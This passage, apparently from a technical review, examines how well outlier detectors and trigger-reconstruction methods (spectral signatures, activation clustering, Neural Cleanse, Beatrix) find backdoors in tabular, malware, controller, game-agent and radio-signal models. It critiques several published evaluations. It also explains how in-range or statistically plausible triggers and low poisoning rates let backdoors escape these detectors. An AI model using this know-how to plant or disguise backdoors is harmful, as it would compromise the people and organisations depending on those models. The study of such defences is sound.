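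DBSCAN caught 94 of the 520 poisoned census rows, but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, more than half the table. In the forest data it caught 2,123 of 9,296 poisoned rows and flagged 63,079 clean ones. Such results are usually summarised by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if most flags are wrong or the detector misses most poisoned rows. The paper reports F1 scores below 0.02 for both tables, although its counts for the forest data give about 0.06. Either figure is far too low for practical use.

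In-range triggers are difficult for these detectors because each value is common in its own column and only the combination is unusual. In the loan example, a random cut on the loan amount, the repayment term or the length of employment leaves the poisoned row with a large group of honest applicants. Distances between rows don't help much either, because the other 65 columns still hold a real applicant's values and account for most of the distance.

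Searching the raw rows for suspicious combinations of values is difficult because 68 columns can form 50,116 groups of three, and many legitimate combinations are also common, such as a popular loan product taken out by people in the same kind of job. Training a network on the poisoned table does part of this search, because a combination that predicts the label so well affects the network's activations. Spectral signatures therefore have an advantage over tests on the raw rows, as long as the trigger changes the activations.

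### Malware data and the choice of columns

Many malware classifiers use tables in which each row describes a program through features such as its file size, number of web addresses and number of sections. Security companies collect the programs from outside sources, and antivirus engines label them. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger, but can't choose the labels. The poisoned rows are therefore correctly labelled as harmless. The attacker wants the trained classifier to label malware with the same trigger as harmless too.

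Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested three detectors on tabular data in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The training set had 600,000 Windows programs, half of them harmless, with 2,351 features each. They added triggers to 6,000 harmless programs, or 1% of the training set. The detectors were Isolation Forest, a version of spectral signatures, and HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that they used in place of activation clustering. All three used the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier instead of activations, so they could be applied to LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, which has no activations.

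The results depended mainly on how well the trigger matched real programs. The table shows how many of the 6,000 poisoned programs, and how many clean ones, each detector removed in the LightGBM tests.

| Detector | Trigger of rare values | Trigger of common values, chosen separately | Trigger of values that occur together in real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 poisoned, 11,184 clean | 6,000 poisoned, 11,480 clean | 204 poisoned, 8,927 clean |
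| Spectral signatures on features | 962 poisoned, 45,000 clean | 961 poisoned, 44,999 clean | 328 poisoned, 45,000 clean |
| HDBSCAN | 3,825 poisoned, 102,251 clean | 3,372 poisoned, 93,430 clean | 1,607 poisoned, 115,282 clean |

Isolation Forest found every poisoned program when the trigger combined values that didn't normally occur together, even if each value was common. Retraining then cut the attack success rate from over 40% to under 1%. When the trigger copied a combination found in real programs, Isolation Forest did little better than chance. However, this disguise also made the attack much weaker, with a success rate of 17% before retraining and about 16% after.

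Spectral signatures did only slightly better than random deletion against the two more conspicuous triggers, and worse against the disguised one. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 15% of harmless programs. A random 15% would include about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones, while the method found 962 and 961 with the conspicuous triggers and 328 with the disguised one. The method had also failed on raw pixels in 2018, and members of the same team concluded in a later paper that such methods are ineffective outside the model's own activations. The malware results are therefore weak evidence about the method as Tran and colleagues designed it.

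Isolation Forest's success depended on the choice of columns. In the 2020 study, it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs when run on all 2,351 features. With so many columns, most random cuts fall on features unrelated to the trigger. Limiting the test to 32 columns worked because the attacker had chosen features that strongly influence the classifier, and the defender knew this. But having few columns does not guarantee detection, since Isolation Forest found nothing in the census table in *CatBack*, which has only 12.

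*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence based on the same idea. The defender keeps only the most important columns, 4 for network traffic and 16 for malware, and uses density-based clustering to group the rows labelled harmless. The defender assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on it together with the malicious rows, which this kind of attack leaves untouched. The model's error is then measured on each remaining group. A group of poisoned rows should have a high error, because a model trained without the trigger has not learned to link the trigger's values to the harmless label. The defender adds the groups with the lowest error, retrains, and repeats this until 80% of the groups are in the training set, then treats the remaining groups as suspect.

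The method needs no trusted clean data and works with decision trees as well as neural networks. In tests on botnet traffic with a tree-based classifier, deleting the suspect groups reduced the attack success rate from 51–88% to 0–6.5%. On malware, the rate fell from 25–99% to 6–21%. A refined rule, which chooses suspects by how much the error changes once a group joins the training set, lowered the malware figure to about 7% or less. With that rule, the method also cut the success rate of the disguised trigger that had escaped all three detectors in 2020, from as much as 49% to under 2%.

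Deleting suspect rows also removes clean data. After deletion, the malware classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless programs. The undefended LightGBM classifier in the 2020 study had flagged 1.1%, but it trained on ten times as many programs. False alarms are expensive for security companies, so the researchers also tried keeping the suspect rows and overwriting their most important columns with values from rows they considered clean. This reduced false alarms but protected the malware classifier poorly. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 59% without any defence.

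The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about their method could accept a lower success rate to reduce the risk of discovery. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies this trade-off, using detectors like those of 2020 to measure how the choice of trigger values affects a defender's chance of finding the poisoned programs.

### What the defender needs

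All of these detectors need the poisoned rows, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have. *PBP* (2024) presents a method these buyers can use to repair malware classifiers.

Spectral signatures also works only if the trigger moves the activations of poisoned rows far enough from those of clean rows with the same label. A conspicuous value in one column usually does this. A trigger may not if it is already associated with the target label, as on HIGGS, or if it is a small shift whose effect varies from row to row. The defender can't measure the distance in advance without knowing which rows are poisoned, so a histogram without a separate group is poor evidence that a table is clean.

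Many companies use decision trees for tabular data, and the attacks by Pleiter and colleagues also worked on them. Decision trees have no activations for a defender to inspect. The defender could train a neural network on the same table to get activations, but the trigger might affect that network differently from the model in use.

With tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, the rows the defender has to check are the labelled examples supplied with each request. These models learn general patterns in advance, then use the examples to predict new rows without further training. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, put a backdoor into those examples. On a table of network traffic, 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 gave an attack success rate of 96% with TabPFN-2.5 and over 99% with TabICL.

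A company that uses such a model could check the examples it supplies for outliers, even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained. The main trigger in these tests set its columns to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check should catch. A subtler trigger would be harder to find, because 10 rows make up only about 1% of the examples labelled harmless. At that share, the condition of Tran and colleagues requires a shift of about 24 standard deviations. Nassiri and colleagues tested no defences but recommend checking where the examples come from and whether their labels are right.

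## Detecting outliers in controllers and raw sensor signals

Researchers have tried spectral signatures and activation clustering on controllers, where the output may be a number instead of a class and poisoned samples may be very rare. The detectors usually failed, and low poisoning rates explain only some of the failures.

### How activation clustering works

The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer as a list of numbers. The defender then groups the lists by label and examines each group separately. Distances between very long lists are a poor guide to which samples are alike, so Chen and colleagues shorten each list to 10 numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which rewrites the data as a mixture of statistically independent parts. Reducing to 6 or 14 numbers worked about equally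 well.

The next step is two-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for whether one of the two groups is poisoned:

- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one of the groups and uses it to classify that group. Clean samples should mostly get the label they already carry, while stop signs mislabelled as speed limits should come back as stop signs.
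- **Relative size.** A poisoned class should split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Clean classes split more evenly in the 2018 tests, at worst 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how clearly the two groups are separated.

For the silhouette score, let $a_i$ be the average distance from sample $i$ to the other samples in its own group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the samples in the other group. The sample's score is

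$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score of the class is the average over all its samples. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they run into each other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 in the 2018 tests and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted clean data to compare with. They found reclassification the most reliable of the three tests.

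On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering step separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly, while the same procedure on raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. The clustering step also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. Their explanation is that the network still represents a poisoned 6 as a 6, because it had to learn how a 6 differs from the merged class. It never had to learn how a 7 differs from an 8, so its representations of the genuine digits in that class stay close together.

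Later work on images found the method less dependable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contain triggered images. The triggers it uses work on models nobody has poisoned. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored among the highest. Guo and colleagues note that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean activations poorly separated.

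### Sorting samples without classes

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both begin by grouping samples by label. If the output is an acceleration, almost every sample has its own label, so the defender has to divide the possible accelerations into ranges.

The choice of ranges affects the result. A cut at zero separates very light braking from very light acceleration, although the traffic may be nearly identical in both cases. Narrower ranges make each set more uniform and can concentrate the poisoned samples in one set. But if genuine traffic rarely requires hard braking, most of the samples in the hard-braking range may be poisoned, and the detector will treat the genuine ones as outliers. Controllers with several outputs need many more sets. A simulated robot with six joints, each with a continuous action, has 64 combinations of ranges even if the defender divides each action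 into only two.

The tests for a poisoned group also need to change. A new controller trained without one group can't assign that group to another class. The defender could compare its actions with the recorded ones, but would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. There is also no reason to expect clean driving data to split into two groups of similar size.

Chen and colleagues' explanation of why their method works also depends on classes. A classifier has to learn what separates a stop sign from a speed limit sign. Because a controller can change its action gradually as the traffic changes, it may never learn a sharp boundary that would keep poisoned samples apart from genuine ones.

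### The traffic controller

Wang and colleagues simulated 21 cars on a circular road 230 metres long. When people drive all the cars, small differences in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. A controller that drives one of the cars can smooth out the traffic in about 50 seconds. The controller is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its inputs are the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

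The researchers planted two backdoors in separate experiments. One makes the car brake and then accelerate so that the traffic jam returns. It is triggered when the controlled car's speed is near 3.94 metres per second, the speed of the car in front is near 3.35, and the gap between them is near 12.31 metres. In one simulation, a state near these values made the car brake at 2.1 metres per second squared, while the clean controller would have accelerated gently, at 0.18. The other backdoor makes the car accelerate into the one in front, whose driver can then make an insurance claim. When its trigger was absent, the controller with this backdoor performed almost as well as the clean one, with an average total reward of 468.2 against 469.2.

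Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples, split into an acceleration set and a deceleration set. For spectral signatures, they plotted how strongly each sample's activations correlated with the direction of greatest variation. With both backdoors, the trigger samples lay inside the distribution of the genuine ones, so deleting the samples with the highest correlations would have removed mostly genuine ones.

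The 800 trigger samples are just under 1% of the total. At that rate, the condition proved by Tran and colleagues requires a shift of about 25 standard deviations between the average activations of genuine and trigger samples. The rate within one set may be higher. If the genuine samples were evenly divided and all the triggers were in the deceleration set, the rate there would be about 2% and the required shift about 17 standard deviations. As with tables, smaller shifts can be enough, and the direction of greatest variation may have little to do with the backdoor. Among braking samples, that direction could reflect how hard the car brakes.

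Activation clustering also failed. The two groups it found did not correspond to genuine and trigger samples, and the silhouette scores were 0.74 for genuine data and 0.75 for poisoned data. Wang and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that the method can't detect their triggers. The score for genuine data is also about five times the upper end of the threshold range that Chen and colleagues suggest, so a defender who used a threshold in that range would have rejected the genuine data.

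A score of 0.74 means that a typical sample is about four times as far from the other group as from its own. Genuine traffic within a set therefore already forms two distinct groups. They might correspond to jammed and flowing traffic, although Wang and colleagues don't identify them. Because two-means splits the genuine data this way, a few poisoned samples can hardly change the average score. Even if 1% of the samples were poisoned and each had the maximum score of 1, the average would rise only from 0.740 to about 0.743.

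Chen and colleagues had worked with much larger poisoned shares, so their thresholds were not meant for a data set like this one. They mostly poisoned 15% of a class when they tested the silhouette score, and on traffic signs they could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.

### Why a plausible trigger is not an outlier

Wang and colleagues had checked the triggers against genuine traffic before they trained the backdoored controller. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a data set while allowing for the spread of each variable and the correlations between them:

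$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\mu$ is the average of the genuine states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. For example, a speed of 4 metres per second and a gap of 2 metres may each be common, but if fast cars usually keep longer gaps, the combination is far from $\mu$.

An alarm set at a distance of 26.98, a limit that included 99% of the genuine samples, would have missed both the congestion trigger and the crash trigger. The centre of the congestion trigger was at 15.48. The crash trigger was even closer, at 8.8, although it describes a car only 2.36 metres behind another and travelling twice as fast.

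These figures are probably squared distances. For three variables, the squared distances of a data set from its own centre average 3, so at most 1% of samples can have a squared distance of 300 or more. An unsquared 99% limit therefore can't exceed the square root of 300, about 17.3. The triggers are inside the limit either way, as long as all the figures use the same scale.

The limit is also unusually high. If the three variables followed a bell-shaped distribution, 99% of the squared distances would be below 11.3, and the congestion trigger would count as an outlier. Genuine traffic evidently includes many states far from the average, and a limit high enough to accept all of them also lets an attacker choose from many triggers without raising an alarm.

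Wang and colleagues used this distance to choose triggers close to genuine traffic, so the triggers can't be outliers by the same measure. The unusual part of a trigger sample is its action, such as hard braking in a state that calls for slight acceleration.

A defender could look for this mismatch by comparing each recorded action with the actions recorded in the most similar states. Guo and colleagues describe a related defence for image classifiers, deep k-nearest neighbours, which compares a sample's label with those of its neighbours in the network's activations. In a controller, this would work only if genuine samples outnumbered poisoned ones near the trigger. With 800 trigger samples in a small region, the nearest neighbours of a poisoned sample may be poisoned too. Wang and colleagues did not test such a check.

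### Agents that play video games

The traffic experiment combines a low poisoning rate, a continuous action and a trigger made of ordinary values, so we can't tell which of them defeated the detectors. An earlier paper, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), put backdoors into agents that play Atari games such as Breakout. The agents take images of the screen as input and choose from a few moves. They learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting their behaviour according to the rewards. The trigger was conspicuous, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of the screen.

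Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The agents then chose the attacker's action at least 99% of the time when the patch was present. With 0.025% of the data poisoned, the condition that guarantees spectral signatures can separate poisoned from clean data requires their mean representations to differ by about 155 standard deviations.

They did not run spectral signatures because they saw no clear way to carry out its last step, retraining without the suspect samples. An agent that retrains in the game may meet new poisoned states. Supervised training on the remaining samples would need the correct action for each state, which nobody knows. These problems affect only the retraining, so a defender could still score the samples and reject the agent if some stood out.

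Activation clustering ran on the Breakout agent but failed. Kiourti and colleagues mainly blame the tiny number of poisoned samples, which did not form their own group. But the method also failed on a set in which 10% of the samples were poisoned. The agent appeared to choose the target action for two different reasons even on clean screens, so two-means clustering separated those two cases and grouped the poisoned samples with one of them.

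With three groups instead of two, the poisoned samples did form their own group. Kiourti and colleagues could see this only because they knew which samples were poisoned. A defender would have to guess the number of groups and then decide which one to distrust.

The Breakout result shows that activation clustering can fail even when the inputs are images, the trigger is a visible patch and the list of actions is short. It also suggests why genuine traffic had a high silhouette score. Controllers may take the same action in quite different situations, and their activations may reflect the situation more strongly than the trigger. Chen and colleagues did not have this problem with their merged class of digits, presumably because their classifier did not need to keep those digits separate.

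### Recorded data for robots and cars

In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns from a fixed file of recorded states, actions and rewards, without acting during training. A defender who downloads such a file has all the samples and can run an outlier detector on them before using the controller.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the samples in four such data sets. Three come from the simulated robots Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, whose states are lists of 11 or 17 sensor values. The trigger for these sets three velocity-related values to their medians in the clean data. The fourth comes from a simulated car that uses camera images to stay in its lane, and the trigger is a small white patch in a corner of the image. The researchers trained controllers on each data set with nine learning algorithms.

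For activation clustering, they reduced the activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They flagged a group if it held less than 35% of the samples. The table gives precision, the share of flagged samples that were poisoned, then recall, the share of poisoned samples that were flagged. All figures are rounded percentages, averaged over five runs.

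| Learning algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Car with camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| BC | 8 / 6 | 6 / 11 | 10 / 79 | 52 / 100 |
| BCQ | 4 / under 2 | 11 / 4 | 9 / 52 | 0 / 0 |
| BEAR | 15 / 20 | 10 / 50 | 9 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| CQL | 19 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 99 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| IQL | 17 / 33 | 10 / 24 | 36 / 100 | 89 / 100 |
| PLAS-P | 18 / 31 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 34 |
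| SAC-off | 19 / 29 | 10 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 9 |
| TD3+BC | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 15 | 92 / 91 |

If 10% of the samples are poisoned, flagging samples at random gives a precision of about 10%, and many of the results for the robots are no better. In the driving data, however, the method found every poisoned sample with no false alarms when the controller had learned with CQL, but found none when it had learned with AWAC, BCQ or BEAR. The learning algorithm evidently strongly affects whether poisoned samples form a separate group.

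Spectral signatures did about as badly as activation clustering on the robots. Gong and colleagues let it remove 1.2 times the true number of poisoned samples, a number a real defender would not know. Its average F1 scores were 0.10 on Hopper, 0.08 on Half-Cheetah and 0.22 on Walker2D, against 0.14, 0.06 and 0.21 for activation clustering. Its best single result on a robot was for IQL on Walker2D, with 63% precision and 74% recall.

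A low poisoning rate can't explain these failures. At a 10% rate, the condition for spectral signatures requires a shift of about 8 standard deviations, a third of what the traffic controller would need. One likely reason is that the attack links the trigger to whichever action is worst in the current state, rather than to a single target action. The poisoned samples therefore have different actions and may not have similar activations. Gong and colleagues also describe clustering genuine and poisoned observations together without first sorting them by action, so the groups could simply reflect different phases of a robot's movement.

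Detection worked better on the driving data, with an average F1 score of 0.34 over both detectors, compared with 0.14 for the robots. Gong and colleagues think this is because the white patch stands out more than a few median sensor values. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the data type, because the images always had the conspicuous trigger and the sensor data always had the in-range one.

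### Triggers that act with a delay

Detectors that examine one sample at a time also have difficulty when the trigger and the harmful action occur at different moments. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into just one agent in a cooperating team in the strategy game StarCraft. The trigger is a short series of movements by an enemy unit, after which the backdoored agent misbehaves for a set period. In a battle with eight agents, the trigger reduced the team's win rate to 3.1%, compared with 95.6% for a clean team.

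Fang and colleagues collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones (about 3.3%) and sorted them into six sets, one for each of five movements and one for attacks. The game's actions are already distinct, so they didn't have to divide a continuous action into ranges. Both detectors still failed. Activation clustering grouped poisoned and clean samples together, and the outlier scores from spectral signatures had roughly the same distribution for both.

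They attribute this to the delay between the trigger and the harmful action. In an image classifier, the trigger and the wrong answer belong to the same sample. In *BLAST*, the enemy unit may have finished its movements by the time the agent does something harmful, so the current observation can look normal. The agents have recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. Some trace of the trigger must remain in that memory to cause the later actions, but it did not stand out in the layer the detectors examined.

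The explanation is plausible, but Fang and colleagues didn't test it by running the detectors on the same agent with an immediate trigger. The earlier failures in Breakout and the traffic simulation involved no such delay. For triggers like theirs, they suggest looking for anomalies in whole sequences of states, which they call an open challenge.

### Radio signals

An ordinary classifier can also take raw sensor data as input. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) studies a network that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the way the signal encodes information. Each sample is a recording of 128 points, with two numbers per point. The trigger is a small phase shift that rotates every point by the same angle. This task has classes and separate samples, so both detectors can run without the changes that a controller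 requires.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu compared two ways of using activations in the last hidden layer to find poisoned samples. One applies Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, which is based on distance from the median, to these activations instead of to trigger sizes. Poisoned samples differed visibly from clean ones when there were 480 per label (60%), but the difference was not statistically significant with 48 (6%). An attack needed only 100 poisoned samples to succeed more than 90% of the time, so the test worked only when the attacker had altered far more data than necessary.

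The other method reduces each sample's activations to two or three numbers with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar samples close together. In a test with 80 poisoned samples, clean and poisoned signals formed distinct clusters, and a classifier separated them with more than 98% accuracy. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu conclude that clustering can reliably detect the attack even when few samples are poisoned.

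The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The clusters were separated by a support vector machine, which learns a boundary from examples already labelled clean or poisoned, and a defender has no such labels. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because if clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, calling every sample clean is right 91% of the time. The result does show that a phase shift leaves a clear trace in the network's activations, so raw sensor input doesn't in itself prevent detection.

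Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also tried to weaken the trigger by rotating the signals at random, as image researchers often do with training images. Accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52% when they rotated only the training data, and to 37% when they also rotated incoming signals. Some types of modulation encode information in the phase, so rotating the signal destroys part of what the classifier needs.

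## Reconstructing the trigger

Outlier detectors need the poisoned samples, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. The buyer can instead search the model for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. This search can run on a table, but if the table has only two classes, the final score is the same whatever the search finds. With more classes, an ordinary column can look like a trigger. Controllers often have no classes, so some researchers search for a change that lowers the controller's reward instead of one that forces a label.

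### How Neural Cleanse searches

Let $f$ be the model, $X$ a set of clean samples and $y_t$ the label to test. Neural Cleanse looks for the mask $M$ and pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\ f(x \odot (1 - M) + \Delta \odot M)\big) + \lambda \sum_j M_j .$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for an altered sample is from $y_t$, so the first sum falls as more samples move to that label. The second sum is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search can return a mask that covers half the picture if $\lambda$ is too small, while a $\lambda$ that is too large shrinks the mask until the trigger no longer works. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger it finds moves more than 99% of clean samples to $y_t$.

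The defender repeats the search for every label. A model with $K$ labels therefore yields $K$ mask sizes, $s_1$ to $s_K$, and the anomaly index of label $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \tilde s|,$$

where $\tilde s$ is the median size. The constant 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index of 2 then means that a mask is about two standard deviations from the median. Neural Cleanse reports a label as the attacker's target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

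In the 2019 tests, the highest index was above 3 in all six backdoored image models and below 2 in their clean counterparts. The reconstructed triggers were roughly right for simple patches. For a 4-by-4 square on handwritten digits, the search found a mask of size 12 instead of 16, in the correct corner. In two face recognisers whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons, the search found much smaller triggers in other places, but these activated the same neurons as the real ones.

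The method's running time and reliability depend on the number of labels. For a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card and wrongly flagged 23 labels along with the right one. A table with seven classes needs only seven searches, so running time is less of a problem. But every model in the 2019 tests had at least ten labels, and the anomaly index is much less useful with fewer.

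### Why two classes always give the same score

Suppose a lender's model has two labels, "will repay" and "will default", and the searches return masks of sizes $a$ and $b$, with $a$ smaller than $b$. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, $(a+b)/2$. Both sizes are $(b-a)/2$ away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also $(b-a)/2$. The index of either label is therefore

$$\frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826 \times (b-a)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.6745 .$$

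For a two-class model, the mask sizes cancel out and the index is always 0.6745, unless the masks are equal in size, in which case the calculation divides zero by zero. The index is the same whether the two labels need changes to 1 and 30 columns or to 15 and 16. No two-class model can reach the threshold of 2, so a defender who relies on the index will accept all of them, including those with the crudest backdoors.

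With three classes, the index of the label with the smallest mask can exceed 2, but only if the gap between the smallest and middle mask sizes is more than about 2.97 times the gap between the middle and largest. Let the sizes be $a$, $b$ and $c$ in increasing order. The median is $b$, and the median absolute deviation is the smaller of $b-a$ and $c-b$. If $b-a$ is smaller, the index is 0.6745 again. Otherwise it is $(b-a)/(1.4826\,(c-b))$.

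For example, mask sizes of 2, 14 and 18 give an index of 2.02, so the defender would reject the model. If the largest mask were 19, the index would fall to 1.62 and the defender would accept the model, even though the suspicious label had not changed. False alarms are also likely. If a clean model's three mask sizes were drawn independently and uniformly from some range, the gap between the smallest and middle sizes would be large enough to raise an alarm about a quarter of the time.

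With more classes the scores vary more freely, although 0.6745 can still occur. If the number of classes is odd, one label has the median mask size and scores 0, and another has the median deviation and so always scores 0.6745.

### Neural Cleanse scores on five tables

In *CatBack*, Tajalli and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three neural networks for each of their five tabular datasets, using the settings of the 2019 paper. Like TabNet, FT-Transformer and SAINT are designed for tabular data. The table below gives the anomaly score of each backdoored model, followed by that of its clean counterpart.

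| Data | Classes | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6744 | 0.3699 / 0.6735 | 0.6694 / 0.6731 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6745 | 0.6716 / 0.6730 | 0.6735 / 0.6744 |
| Credit-card transactions | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6744 | 0.6744 / 0.6744 | 0.6644 / 0.6856 |
| HIGGS | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6844 | 0.6699 / 0.6838 | 0.6740 / 0.6846 |
| Forest cover | 7 | 0.0033 / 0.0091 | 1.5170 / 0.6742 | 0.0046 / 1.9131 |

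All the scores are below 2, and Tajalli and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse failed completely and that their attack is stealthy. But four of the five tables have two classes, and with two classes the formula can give only 0.6745. Of the 24 scores for those tables, 23 lie between 0.664 and 0.686, and the other, for the backdoored SAINT model on the census data, is 0.3699. The formula doesn't explain that score or the smaller differences from 0.6745. All four scores above 0.68 belong to clean models.

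Tajalli and colleagues found that most scores were about 0.67 and take this as a sign that the masks were within the normal range around the median. In a bell curve, half of all values do lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, but with two classes the score is about 0.67 however unusual the masks are. Even a backdoor that anyone could switch on by changing one column would have had the same score.

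The two-class scores are therefore not evidence that the attack is stealthy or that the search failed, since the search may have found the trigger and produced a very small mask for the target label. The mask sizes would be more informative, especially compared with those of clean models trained on the same table. Pleiter and colleagues, whose team included all three *CatBack* researchers, had already noted that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes.

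Only the forest data, which have seven classes, test the method. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three networks, and in two of them the clean version scored higher than the backdoored one. In the SAINT model, the backdoor raised the score from 0.67 to 1.52, still below the threshold. The highest score, 1.91, came from a clean TabNet model. If the scores refer to the target label, its mask was almost exactly the median size in the backdoored FT-Transformer and TabNet models, so it did not look suspicious.

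The type of trigger may partly explain these three misses. Neural Cleanse looks for a few values to overwrite, while the *CatBack* trigger adds a shift to the values already in the row. A small shift across many columns can be hard to imitate with a small mask. Without scores for a simpler trigger on the same data, we can't tell whether Neural Cleanse fails on this table in general or only against this attack.

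### Beatrix has the same problem

Tajalli and colleagues also tested Beatrix, a detector from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) designed for triggers that differ from image to image, which earlier detectors often miss. For each input, Beatrix computes the correlations between activations in different channels of a network layer. It then measures how far these correlations fall outside the range found in clean samples with the same predicted label.

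To find the target label, Beatrix uses this measure to split the inputs in each class into two groups. For each class, it calculates a number $R$ that reflects how differently the two groups' activations are distributed. As in Neural Cleanse, it then divides the distance of each class's $R$ from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. It flags a label if the result is at least $e^2$, or about 7.4.

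The two-class result therefore also applies to Beatrix. Both labels score 0.6745 whatever the activations look like, and the logarithm of 0.6745 is −0.394. Tajalli and colleagues report logarithms, and 11 of their 12 scores for two-class tables are −0.394. The other score, for SAINT on the credit-card data, is −9.21. Having only two classes is enough to produce −0.394, although Tajalli and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the activations of poisoned samples are close to the median.

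On the forest data, the scores were −0.394 for FT-Transformer, −0.04 for SAINT and 0.11 for TabNet. The FT-Transformer score resembles the two-class scores, but it is informative here. With seven classes, one label always has this value, and here it was apparently the target label, which means that the target class differed from the median by a typical amount. All three scores are far below the threshold of 2, so Beatrix did miss these backdoors.

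A bank with a two-class model could still use the first part of Beatrix, which checks single inputs without comparing classes. The defender sets a limit, such as one that 95% of clean samples stay below, and treats any input above it as suspicious. In the 2022 tests on four image collections, 30 clean images per class were enough for this check. The scores in *CatBack* come from the comparison between classes, so they don't show whether the check on single inputs would have caught the poisoned rows.

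### When one column decides the answer

Having more classes doesn't help if clean models also respond to very small changes. Pleiter and colleagues found such models with their column-by-column search. For each column, they tried every possible value in all the test rows, including values slightly outside the column's normal range, and recorded which classes the model predicted. If a trigger uses only one column, one of that column's values should make the model predict the same class for almost every row.

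In the forest data, even a clean model had values that acted like triggers, with high elevations consistently leading to class 6. In the backdoored model, the real trigger led to class 4, the attacker's target, but an elevation near 500 also sent every row to class 5. A defender who didn't know the target would have found both and had no way to tell which was the real trigger.

The clean model was probably working as it should. Some trees grow only at high altitudes, so elevation is good evidence of forest type. If someone overwrites only the elevation, a good model's prediction may well change.

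Triggers that use two columns raise a further difficulty in the loan data. Changing only one of the two columns did not always activate the backdoor. In a clean model, however, setting the column "sub_grade", the lender's detailed credit rating, to a single value moved more than 90% of the predictions to one class. Pleiter and colleagues expect a search for the smallest trigger to choose this one-column change over the real two-column trigger. Adding a column to the trigger therefore makes it harder to find, because the false triggers stay the same size.

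An exhaustive search also becomes impractical for triggers that use more columns. A defender who tries 20 values for each of the 68 columns in the loan data needs 1,360 tests to check single columns and about 401 million to check every combination of three. Each test runs the model on the whole test set. The in-range triggers in the same study used three columns.

Ignoring influential columns such as elevation would hide the real trigger as well as the false ones, because Pleiter and colleagues put their in-range triggers in the three most influential columns. When they used a less influential column, slope, the false triggers disappeared and a search could find the real one, provided that it used only that column. They expect this kind of defence to do slightly better on tables where all columns matter about equally.

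*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. For photographs, it is easy to assume that a small patch in the corner should not determine how the picture is classified. Tables have no equally general rule, because whether one column should decide the answer depends on what it measures.

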